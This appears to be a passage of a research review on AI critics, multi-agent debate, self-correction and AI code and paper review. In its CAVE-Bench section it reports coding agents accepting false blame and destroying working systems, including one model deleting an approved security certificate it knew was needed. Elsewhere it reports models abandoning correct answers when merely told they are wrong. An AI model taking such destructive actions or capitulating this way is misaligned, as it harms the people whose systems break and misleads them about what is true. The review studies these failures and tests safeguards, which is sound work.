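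Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the critical role, stayed critical in all 22 cases where it gave a statement's facts the lowest rating, in 78% of those it rated one step higher (selectively distorted), and in none of the 56 it rated neutral or better. Claude Sonnet 4.6, in the charitable role, was charitable whenever it found a statement largely plausible, about half the time when the statement was an opinion or couldn't be verified, and never when it found the facts distorted.

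Mistral Large kept the charitable role in 67% of the English assessments and Claude in 39%. When Claude abandoned the role, it often attacked the statement, while Mistral more often became neutral. However, Mistral also judged the assessments, including its own.

These percentages are an imperfect measure of stubbornness. The charitable prompt included a rule that gave the fact-check priority, so an advocate that dropped its role may have been following instructions. The advocates also gave the factual ratings themselves, and an advocate that has turned against a statement will tend to rate it lower. Dietrich measured which side the advocates took, but not whether their arguments improved the final assessment.

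For checking work, a critic assigned to object may be preferable if it stops when the facts support the work, because one that never stops would object to every correct plan.

### Discussion compared with voting

Discussion needs several models or several calls, and these can improve accuracy even when the models don't exchange arguments. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, NeurIPS 2025) separated the effect of having several answers from the effect of discussing them. Five copies of a model answered questions from seven benchmarks, then revised their answers over several rounds after seeing one another's responses. The researchers compared a vote on the final answers with a vote on the initial ones.

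In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) made a fairer comparison using 23 small open models. They tested a three-round debate among three agents, which produces nine answers, against a vote over nine independent answers.

| Study and model | Single answer | Debate | Vote | Answers generated, debate and vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 15 and 5 |
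| Choi and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% | 15 and 5 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, average of 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% | 9 and 9 |

For each model, Choi and colleagues report the best average score among nine versions of debate, yet voting still scored higher with a third as many answers. In the other study, debate and voting performed about equally, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens because the agents had to reread one another's responses.

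Choi and colleagues explain the result with a simple model of belief. Suppose five identical agents each start with a tally of 3 points for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so each answers correctly 60% of the time. Each agent then sees all five answers and adds a point to its tally for whichever answer each agent gave. On average, three of the five are correct, which makes the tally 6 to 4, still 60%. Individual agents become more or less accurate, but their expected accuracy stays the same, a property called a martingale. If the agents answer independently, a majority vote on the same five answers is right about 68% of the time.

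This theory assumes that agents count answers without weighing the arguments, which leaves out the main benefit a devil's advocate is supposed to bring. In the withheld-dissent model, this assumption corresponds to a γ of zero, meaning that reconsidering is as likely to lead away from the correct answer as towards it. But the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat across rounds in the experiments, so their arguments didn't help much.

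The practical remedies Choi and colleagues tested favour the majority. In one, an agent keeps its answer if it matches the previous round's majority. This raised Qwen's average in a two-round debate from about 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote. A devil's advocate argues against the majority, so it can help only where the majority is wrong often enough or the agents can tell a good objection from a bad one.

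Giving agents different characters didn't help either. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned unusual reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans, average debate accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. These characters weren't told to disagree, so this is only indirect evidence about devil's advocates. Debates between different models scored 1.04 percentage points below votes among the same models.

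Other recent comparisons mostly agree. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that debate between copies of small models used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each model correct itself alone, for equal or lower accuracy. An exception is *Remember and Reweight* (2026), where debate with a memory of past experience and estimates of confidence beat a vote with the same number of calls. The memory gave the agents information that the voters lacked. Even so, debate rarely corrected a misconception that most of the agents shared, and accuracy on economics questions of this kind stayed below 10%.

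Debate may be worthwhile on uncertain cases. In Baba and Chudziak's essay task, debating only the 14% of cases where the manager was least confident gave a macro F1 score of 0.585 (macro F1 is an average of accuracy measures for the three labels). Debating every case scored 0.561, about the same as the manager alone (0.562). The stronger model used as the judge scored 0.578 without debate. The differences are small, and the researchers chose the confidence threshold using results from the same test set.

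Almost all of these comparisons measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether an assigned dissenter would make a group's stated confidence more realistic. In the two-sided debates described earlier, models became more confident as they argued.

### What forced disagreement changes

An assigned dissenter can change the tone of a discussion while changing few answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. The models reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies when given friendly instructions, and in 10% to 19% when given hostile ones. But they kept their original choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons between the start and end of a debate.

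Qian then secretly told one model in each pair to oppose its partner's main conclusion. Strong agreement in the partner's replies fell from 50.0% to 6.3%, but the partner changed its choice in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the intervention, a difference of about four cases in 300. Nemeth's explanation for people is that they discount someone who is pretending. That can't explain the weak effect here, because the partner wasn't told that the opposition was assigned.

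Besides making final choices, two of the models in this study rated how strongly they endorsed their own earlier statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Qwen's rating was 5.5 after forced opposition, compared with 6.8 after neutral filler text, while Inkling's barely moved. The questions had no correct answers, so nobody can say whether Qwen's lower rating was justified or whether the other models should have changed their choices. Qian also didn't compare debate with voting using equal amounts of computation.

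Models did change their choices when they accepted an objection. In one case, a partner pointed out that people ordinarily read the survey question in a way the model hadn't considered. Qian suggests giving agents different information or tools instead of relying on differences in their behaviour, but didn't test this.

### When an objection adds information

If a dissenter must always object, the fact that it objected is no evidence that the work is faulty. Suppose 20 of 100 plans are faulty. A critic that is free to approve might object to 14 of the faulty plans and 8 of the sound ones, so 64% of the plans it objects to are faulty. A critic that must object will object to all 100, of which only 20% are faulty. A judge that trusts the second critic's objections as much as the first's will reject many sound plans.

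A forced objection can therefore help only through its content. The dissenter may have evidence the others lack, as on the hiring panels, or may point out a relevant fact they overlooked, like the radiation risk in the medical case. Someone also has to be able to check the claim, or the group is left choosing between two plausible arguments.

An agent required to disagree is less likely to add anything new when all the agents run on the same model and read the same material, because it will often share the others' errors. If the group is right, the instruction to disagree pushes it towards a weak or invented objection. It is safer to let the dissenter report that it found no substantial fault, and to ask it to support any objection with a specific fact, calculation or test. Before adopting this design, a team can compare its results with those of a vote that uses the same number of tokens,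 and count how many answers the dissenter corrects and how many it makes wrong.

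## What happens when an agent acts on an objection

Acting on an objection may fix a run that would have failed or break one that would have succeeded, so a critic can predict failure well and still reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) shows how to count both effects. In its experiment, a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 lowered one agent's task completion rate by 26 percentage points.

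### The break-even failure rate

Suppose an agent attempts N tasks alone, then attempts the same tasks with a critic. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Fails with the critic | Succeeds with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovery) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disruption) | D |

Recoveries raise the success rate by C/N and disruptions lower it by B/N. If p is the share of tasks the agent fails alone, the recovery rate is r = C/(A + C) and the disruption rate is d = B/(B + D). Then C/N equals p·r and B/N equals (1 − p)·d, so

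change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even failure rate:

p* = d / (r + d)

The critic helps only if the agent fails often enough that the failures the objections fix outnumber the successes they spoil. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time without the critic, its recovery rate (the share of would-be failures that become successes) must be more than four times its disruption rate (the share of would-be successes that become failures).

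The formula rearranges the counts, so it is always true of tasks already run. It becomes a prediction when a team measures r and d in a small pilot and applies them to other tasks. Vasudev and colleagues did this with 50 tasks from ALFWorld, the simulated household. Their agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed 89% of the time without the critic. With the critic, the recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate was 56%.

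- Break-even failure rate: 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) = 82%
- Expected gain: 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or about 4.5 points

The critic ruined more than half of the successful runs, but there were so few of them that it still came out ahead.

The same two rates also determine the success rate that repeated revision approaches. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as r/(r + d), whatever the starting success rate. With a recovery rate (r) of 20% and a disruption rate (d) of 5%, the limit is 80%, so a model that starts at 60% improves and one that starts at 90% gets worse. The formula assumes that r and d stay the same from round to round, which fitted five rounds of self-correction reasonably well.

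### What the critic did to three agents

The critic in Vasudev and colleagues' experiment was a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained to predict from each step whether the whole run would fail. When it predicted a chance of failure above 60%, the system, depending on the method, either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again (rollback) or let the action stand and added a warning that the critic predicted failure. The critic could intervene up to three times per task.

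The team tried each method with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, for four versions in total. They tested three agents on HotPotQA (questions that require combining several facts), GAIA and ALFWorld.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone | Success with the critic, four versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7% to 54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7% to 70.3% |
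| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7% to 38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9% to 14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% to 31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2% to 16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9% to 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4% to 15.8% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3% to 16.6% |

No version beat the agent alone on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, the hardest of the three, the largest gain was 2.8 points.

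All the disruptions the team analysed began in the first two steps, on tasks the agent would have solved almost immediately. One question was which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent had the answer, but the critic objected and the agent began a search. The critic objected to the search too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax gave no answer to 46.1% of the HotPotQA questions with the critic, compared with 3.3% without it.

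The AUROC of 0.94 makes this critic sound more accurate than it was in use, because a critic can rank runs well and still put many good ones on the wrong side of a threshold. In one Qwen run on HotPotQA, the critic intervened at least three times on 78 of 100 tasks, although the agent had solved 58 of the 100 alone. So the critic intervened at least three times on at least 36 tasks that the agent could solve by itself. The test set for the AUROC also came from only 21 tasks.

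Adjusting the critic's threshold didn't solve the problem. At the best of six thresholds, Qwen's success rate was 54%, still below its 57% without the critic. At the usual threshold it was 51%, compared with 49% when Qwen was interrupted at random about as often. Forbidding interventions before about the sixth step gave 53%. More detailed feedback had mixed effects. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to go with the warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

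### The limit for a perfect critic

A perfect critic would intervene only in runs that were going to fail, so its disruption rate would be zero and the gain would be p·r. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this limit for rollback on HotPotQA and compared it with running the agent twice and always picking the better attempt.

| Agent | Alone | Perfect critic | Better of two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
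| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Even a perfect critic would not prevent most failures, because these agents recovered from only about 11% to 18% of them when interrupted. A complete second attempt succeeded in more of these cases, and it can't disrupt the first attempt because both finish before anyone chooses between them.

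But the successful attempt still has to be identified, and a second attempt roughly doubles the compute. When one attempt succeeded and the other failed, choosing by the critic's scores gave the right one in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. A language model that judged only the answers did about as well as chance. These samples are tiny, but they show that the team's own selectors fell far short of the upper limit in the last column.

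### How much of the disruption is chance

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next, even without a critic. A study that compares one run without a critic to one run with a critic therefore counts every such change as a recovery or disruption caused by the critic.

Choosing the better of two attempts raised Qwen's score by 11 points, which shows how large this effect could be. If both attempts were plain runs, then out of every 100 tasks, the second succeeded on about 11 that the first had failed. On average, it must also have failed about 11 that the first had completed. A plain rerun would therefore appear to have a recovery rate of 26% (11/43) and a disruption rate of 19% (11/57). In the one Qwen run that Vasudev and colleagues break down, the critic produced 11 disruptions and 7 recoveries, so chance could account for all the disruptions. A smaller analysis in the same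 paper puts the gain from choosing the better attempt at 5.3 points, which would imply about half as much chance variation.

Chance changes in the two directions tend to cancel out, so the success rates are still a fair test. MiniMax's losses are clearly not due to chance, since it solved 61% to 69% of the HotPotQA tasks in its three runs alone and 35% to 40% in its three runs with uncalibrated rollback. But chance does inflate the separate estimates of r and d, and a team would carry those estimates over to new tasks.

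The pilot estimates are especially uncertain. With a success rate of 10.7%, each run of 50 tasks had about five successes, and the disruption rate d depends only on those. The published percentages are consistent with a total across three runs of 16 successes, of which 9 were disrupted, and 134 failures, of which 16 were recovered. If those were the counts, the true disruption rate could plausibly be anywhere from 33% to 77%. A split at least as uneven as 16 recoveries to 9 disruptions would also occur about 23% of the time if the critic made no difference.

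On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen alone succeeded 5.8% of the time. From that baseline, the pilot's rates would predict a gain of about 8 points, but the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8. These gains are in the direction the pilot predicted, but even the direction is uncertain. The largest of the four had a one-sided p-value of 0.014, which, if uncorrected, rises to about 0.056 after allowing for the four versions.

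The paper's pooled counts of recoveries and disruptions are also hard to reconcile with its success rates. They show 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions for GLM across HotPotQA and GAIA, which would be a large gain, yet GLM didn't improve on either benchmark. The paper gives MiniMax a disruption-to-recovery ratio of 7.3 to 1, but the counts for MiniMax are 62 and 61, a ratio of about 1 to 1.

A sound pilot needs more runs than this one had. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about nine runs per agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compared six coding agents over three runs each. In four of the six model setups, the gap between the best and worst agents was about the same as the gap between two runs of one agent. A team can measure how much results vary by chance by adding a second plain run as a control. Better still, it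 can save the agent's state when the critic objects, then continue several times from that point with and without the objection.

### Retrying without the criticism

Studies of revision need a similar control, because extra attempts can help even without criticism, as they did with plans. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested this with small Qwen coding models on 378 programming tasks. A model got up to eight retries if its program failed the tests.

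| What the model saw on each retry | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retries | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| The task only | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| The failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test results | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, plus an instruction to diagnose the failure | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

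The smallest model scored 6.1 points lower when it retried with test results than when it was asked again from scratch, although the test results appear to help by 12.2 points when the comparison is with no retries. Models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they saw only the task.

The penalty had almost vanished at 7 billion parameters, so it may not apply to current frontier models. Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *A-PROS*, found that keeping a history of earlier attempts helped on competitive programming problems. In a test on 47 problems, keeping the full record raised the share solved by 8.5 to 10.6 percentage points compared with discarding it, though the margin of error included zero. On a set of 367 problems, GPT-5 solved 39 at first and 85 to 90 after three rounds of advice from a critic model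 and verdicts from an online judge. A critique can help small models too. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), adding a self-critique step to a revision process raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on a mathematics test from 55.6% to 58.0%.

In the programming experiments by Verma and by Tabassum and colleagues, the loop stops as soon as the tests or the judge accept a program. It therefore never breaks a correct program, so d is zero and the only question is how much the feedback raises r.

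### Self-correction since 2023

Without such a test, the model has to decide whether to change its answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that this lowers accuracy. In its experiments, models answered a question, reviewed the answer and then answered again. After one review, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% on school mathematics problems, and GPT-3.5's fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on common-sense questions.

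Earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 95.5% to 97.5%, because no right answer could become wrong. Without the correct answers to guide it, revision would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than 4.7% of the right answers, even if it fixed every wrong one.

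Newer results are more favourable. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on SAT problems and BBEH. In a SAT problem, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, so it can easily check its answer. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning questions, many of which are harder to check.

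*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on choosing among four designs for a computer system that serves language models. A simulator recommended one design, but the researchers had planted an error in the simulator that made its recommendation wrong in only half the problems. After choosing, each model reviewed its choice and named any flaw in the simulator that it thought mattered.

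The table converts some of the published counts into recovery and disruption rates.

| Task and model | Failure rate before review | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Break-even | Change in success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 65% | 50% | 6% | 11% | +30.3 points |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +18.0 points |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 points |
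| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 25% | 3% | 12% | +1.1 points |
| System design, GPT-5.6 Terra | 49% | 20% | 17% | 46% | +1.1 points |
| System design, GPT-6 Astra | 12% | 67% | 1% | 1% | +7.5 points |

Haiku changed none of its correct SAT answers to wrong ones but did so with 38% of its correct BBEH answers, so the task matters as much as the model. In the design problems, review corrected 179 choices across all 13 models and made 50 correct choices wrong. GPT-6 Astra corrected 14 and made one wrong, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and made 15 wrong. The gains can't all be credited to self-criticism, because neither study compared review with an equally long second attempt, and Hwang and colleagues' models could open files during review that they had skipped before.

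The design problems also show that a valid criticism can lead to a bad change. GPT-6.1 Sol identified the planted error in 171 of 174 responses, but in 18 of those 171 it treated the error as a reason to drop a recommendation that was still correct.

Models also respond to the mere claim that they are wrong. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. When they told the model its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, it gave up 22% to 32% of its correct answers, compared with 3% to 6% after a neutral request to review the answer. It also corrected about 6% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong. At those rates, telling the model it was wrong would improve its overall accuracy only if it failed more than about 80% of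 the time, and it failed 59% to 72% of the time.

A model's response can also depend on where a claim appears to come from. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models pointed out and rejected a false claim more often when it appeared to come from an outside source than when the same words appeared in their own reasoning.

### False accusations against finished work

An agent that wrongly "fixes" a working system can take it offline, whereas a wrong answer in a chat can be replaced. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks, to measure this. In each task, a message, a file or the agent's own notes wrongly identifies correct work as the cause of a later problem. In some tasks the agent inherits the work along with records that support it, and in others it has just done the work itself.

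For example, an infrastructure lead blames an approved security certificate for a mismatch on a website and asks the agent to sort it out. The workspace contains the ticket that approved the certificate, but the evidence that would settle the matter is on the provider's dashboard, which the agent can't reach. The right response is to leave the certificate alone and ask for that evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that no replacement existed and that removing it would disable secure connections.

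Mao and colleagues measure harm by replaying a fixed set of later events on the system as the agent left it:

harm = failed events / all events

Every scored run starts at zero. In the certificate task, the replay makes 60 secure connections, which all succeed if the approved certificate is still in place and all fail if the agent removed it. The replay part of the score doesn't depend on another model's opinion, but a model judges whether the agent accepted the blame and used the evidence.

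The team ran 14 models in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The share of runs with any damage ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Claude Opus 5 damaged work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had first cited the evidence that supported the work. Weaker models more often accepted the blame and then made the change.

The damage rate also depended on the software running the agent. Grok 4.5 caused damage in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code and 43.1% in OpenCode. Average harm was nearly the same whether agents had just finished and verified the work themselves or had inherited it, and they used the supporting evidence less often for work they had just finished.

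### Gates between criticism and action

Mao and colleagues tested three safeguards with GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3:

- **Evidence rule.** An instruction tells the agent not to undo or delete verified work unless the workspace contains new evidence that someone can check independently.
- **Gate on irreversible actions.** The software blocks a destructive action until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms a second time.
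- **Live-signal gate.** The same gate switches on only when the recent transcript suggests that the agent has accepted false blame or overlooked evidence.

| Safeguard | Severity of false confessions (0–100) | Average harm (0–100) | Runs with damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 34.4 | 41.9% |
| Evidence rule | 16.3 | 11.4 | 13.2% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 21.6 | 9.6 | 11.9% |
| Live-signal gate | 17.1 | 8.9 | 10.8% |

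The live-signal gate cut average harm by 74%, but the simpler gate cut it by 72% and the written rule by 67%. The rule alone is a good start for a team with no access to the agent's software.

All the accusations in CAVE-Bench are false, so the benchmark measures only disruption. An agent that ignored every complaint would cause no harm and look perfectly safe. The safeguards also require evidence, which is deliberately missing from the workspace in these tasks. In ordinary use, the evidence for a justified complaint may be on a partner's system or a customer's screen, and the same rule would delay the repair until a person confirmed the complaint.

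*Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) shows this trade-off in a small test where a model revised 200 answers after broad or narrow arithmetic feedback. With broad feedback, the model corrected five of the 76 wrong answers but spoiled three of the 124 correct ones. With narrow feedback, it corrected only one and spoiled none. The final scores were almost identical, at 126 correct answers with broad feedback and 125 with narrow.

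Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how much of the work is faulty. Suppose acting on objections recovers 30% of failures and disrupts 20% of successes. A gate might cut disruptions by 74%, to 5.2% of successes, but also halve recoveries, to 15% of failures.

| Failure rate without the critic | Change with no gate | Change with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −5.0 points | +0.9 points |
| 80% | +20.0 points | +11.0 points |

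The gate turns a loss into a small gain when most of the work is sound, but it removes almost half of the benefit when most of the work is faulty. A team could find out which case applies by sending its agent a mix of justified and unjustified complaints, with the gate on and off, and counting both the repairs the gate blocks and the damage it prevents.

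## AI criticism read by people

A person who receives an AI reviewer's objections has to find out which ones are right and which are worth acting on. Safeguards like those in CAVE-Bench add to this work, because they hold a disputed change until a person confirms it. If each objection takes t minutes to check on average, and a share q of the objections prove useful, then

time per useful objection = t / q

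If checking an objection takes 10 minutes, a reader spends an average of 20 minutes finding each useful one when half are useful, and 100 minutes when one in ten is.

### Complaints about scientific papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, from November 2026, measured how many errors AI reviewers find in real papers and how many of their complaints are false. The researchers made four copies of each of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They left one copy unchanged and planted four errors in each of the other three: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in a claim about a cited paper, and one general error, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results.

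Across the three altered copies, every type of error appeared once at each of three severities. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one might be an equation whose units don't match. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 planted errors in total.

Twelve systems reviewed the papers, and three models from different companies voted on whether each review had found each error. One of the twelve was the researchers' own system, Skepthical, which checks equations with algebra software, numbers with code, and citations against the cited papers. The single models received either a one-sentence request for a referee report or a 978-line prompt based on Skepthical's instructions.

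| Reviewer | Astrophysics errors found | Machine-learning errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.5, long prompt | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long prompt | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long prompt | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% |

With a shortened version of the long prompt, GPT-5.5 alone found 68.9% of the astrophysics errors and 76.1% of the machine-learning errors, so Skepthical's extra components added little overall. They did help with astrophysics citations, where Skepthical found 46.7% of the errors and no other system found more than 26.7%. Claude Code, another of the twelve systems, could also download the cited papers but never did.

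The clean copies showed how often the complaints were false. GPT-4.1 picked out the definite complaints from each review and sorted them by subject. Panels of models then judged the general and citation complaints, with the relevant papers attached. Python code tested the numerical complaints, and Skepthical's own mathematics module tested the mathematical ones.

Skepthical's complaints were clearly false 2.8% of the time on the astrophysics papers and 4.0% of the time on the machine-learning papers. The rate for single models with the long prompt ranged from 3.4% to 22.7%. Skepthical made 106 complaints about the 15 astrophysics papers, or about seven per paper, and three were clearly false, so an author would have little trouble sorting through them.

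Complaints about mathematics deserve the most suspicion. Across the systems built on frontier models, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general complaints. Half of all the false complaints were about mathematics.

These rates probably understate how often the reviewers make false complaints. They count only clearly false complaints, not ambiguous ones, and the first step left out tentative ones. Skepthical's mathematics module also judged Skepthical's own mathematical complaints, so it could repeat a mistake it had made as a reviewer. A person checked the panel's decisions about planted errors for one paper, but nobody checked the false complaints in a similar way. A true complaint may also be too minor to matter to the author, and the audit didn't measure importance.

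### Wrong comments and unwanted ones

Software developers judge usefulness more directly, because they decide whether to act on each comment. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,073 comments that had received replies in 239 open-source projects between September 2023 and September 2025. The comments came from CodeRabbit, an agent that reviews pull requests (proposed changes to a program). Developers accepted 36.4% of these comments, discussed 7.3% with colleagues and rejected 56.3%.

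| Reason for rejection | Share of rejections |
|---|---|
| The problem didn't exist | 43.3% |
| The developer had chosen the weaker solution on purpose | 23.7% |
| The developer preferred another style | 18.3% |
| The comment was outside the purpose of the change | 10.0% |
| Someone had already dealt with the problem | 4.7% |

In one false alarm, CodeRabbit warned that a page would load more results forever. The developer replied that the server decides whether there is another page, so the loop would end. In another case, CodeRabbit correctly pointed out that a function had no error handling, but the developer had left it out deliberately because they were building a prototype.

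Lin and colleagues class 58.0% of the rejected comments as invalid and 42.0% as valid but at odds with the developers' practices. Their invalid group includes out-of-scope and redundant comments, many of which may have been true. If only comments that report non-existent problems count as wrong, 43% of the rejected comments were wrong, and the rest were unwanted for other reasons. By that count, about a quarter of all the comments with replies were false alarms.

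Both figures depend on the developers being right. GPT-5.1 assigned most of the reasons by reading the replies, and nobody tested whether each disputed bug was real. The results also leave out more than 90% of CodeRabbit's comments in these projects, because only 31,073 of 332,693 received a reply. They therefore miss cases where a developer fixed a bug or ignored a trivial remark without replying.

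Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied unresolved comments by three other agents, Copilot, Cursor and Codex. They sorted 470 discussions by hand. In 114, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. Of the 352 others that fitted a category, 112 concerned deliberate design decisions, 67 concerned incorrect suggestions, and only 11 concerned comments dismissed as having little value. Trivial comments are probably more common than that, since few people bother to answer them, and only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments drew any reply.

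### What counts as an accepted comment

Published acceptance rates range from 7% to more than 70%, mainly because researchers count different things. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing a fault.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compares code suggestions by agents and people in 300 open-source projects. The study counted a suggestion as adopted only if the code moved closer to it and the change became part of the program. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that the software company Atlassian built and used in more than 1,900 of its own repositories. That study counted comments that led to a code change. *Using LLMs to support Firefox developers*, a FOSDEM conference talk, covers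 a trial at Mozilla and the games company Ubisoft in which human reviewers decided whether to use comments that a model had drafted.

| Source | What counts as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9%, depending on the agent | – |
| Tantithamthavorn and colleagues | The code changes afterwards | 38.7% | 44.5% |
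| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | – |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged code follows the suggestion | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| FOSDEM | A reviewer accepts the drafted comment | 8.1% at Mozilla, 7.2% at Ubisoft | – |

The highest rates come from counting resolved comments, which is the weakest test because a developer can close a discussion without changing anything. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* cites a rate of 73.8% at the manufacturer Beko, which also counts resolved comments. OpenAI's figure of 52.7% for its reviewer counts code changes, so it is comparable to Atlassian's.

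The low adoption rate that Zhong and colleagues found for agents' suggestions understates how useful the criticism was. In a sample of 383 suggestions that developers didn't adopt, 28.7% were incorrect, but in another 24.0% the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the objection was useful even though the proposed code wasn't. A further 16.4% were unnecessary or concerned something the code already handled, and 10.2% conflicted with a preference. Some of the "human" suggestions may also have come from AI tools that people used through their own accounts.

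At Mozilla and Ubisoft, the model's comments had to be good enough for a reviewer to send to a colleague. One developer in the trial said the model found plausible flaws, but most of its suggestions belonged in development rather than review. Authors might have welcomed the same suggestions while they were still writing the code.

A thumbs-up is weaker evidence than any of these outcomes because it measures satisfaction, and a developer can like a comment that is wrong. *HalluJudge* (2026) reports that Atlassian's developers gave a thumbs-up to 370 of the 557 AI comments they reacted to.

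### The cost of sorting objections

Atlassian also found that with the tool, the median time to complete a pull request fell by 30.8% and people wrote 35.6% fewer review comments. Neither number measures how long developers spent sorting through the AI's comments. People may have written fewer comments because the tool's comments already covered the obvious points, or because they were reading the code less carefully.

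*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) estimates how long people take to check warnings from static analysers, programs that scan code for suspicious patterns and produce many false warnings. When a model explained each warning, the average time a person needed to check it fell from about 10 minutes to about 3.

If CodeRabbit's comments took as long to check as the warnings, developers who accept 36.4% of them would spend about 27 minutes per accepted comment at the slower speed and about 8 at the faster one. Explanations can therefore save as much time as a large improvement in accuracy. But the warnings were mainly about memory errors, which have clearer patterns than most bugs, and a persuasive explanation could also lead people to the wrong answer faster.

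A comment is also easier to act on when it includes a ready-made fix. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, people acted on 75.5% of comments that included code they could apply directly and 64.6% of those that didn't. This gap doesn't show that the comments with code were more often right, since developers may find it easier to apply a fix than to dispute it.

Tools can also save time by hiding comments that developers will probably reject. Lin and colleagues trained small models to predict rejection, and the best reached an F1 score of 76%, compared with 64% for large models that were only prompted. Atlassian's tool already uses two filters. One model removes comments that don't match the change, and another, trained on what happened to past comments, removes those unlikely to lead to a code change.

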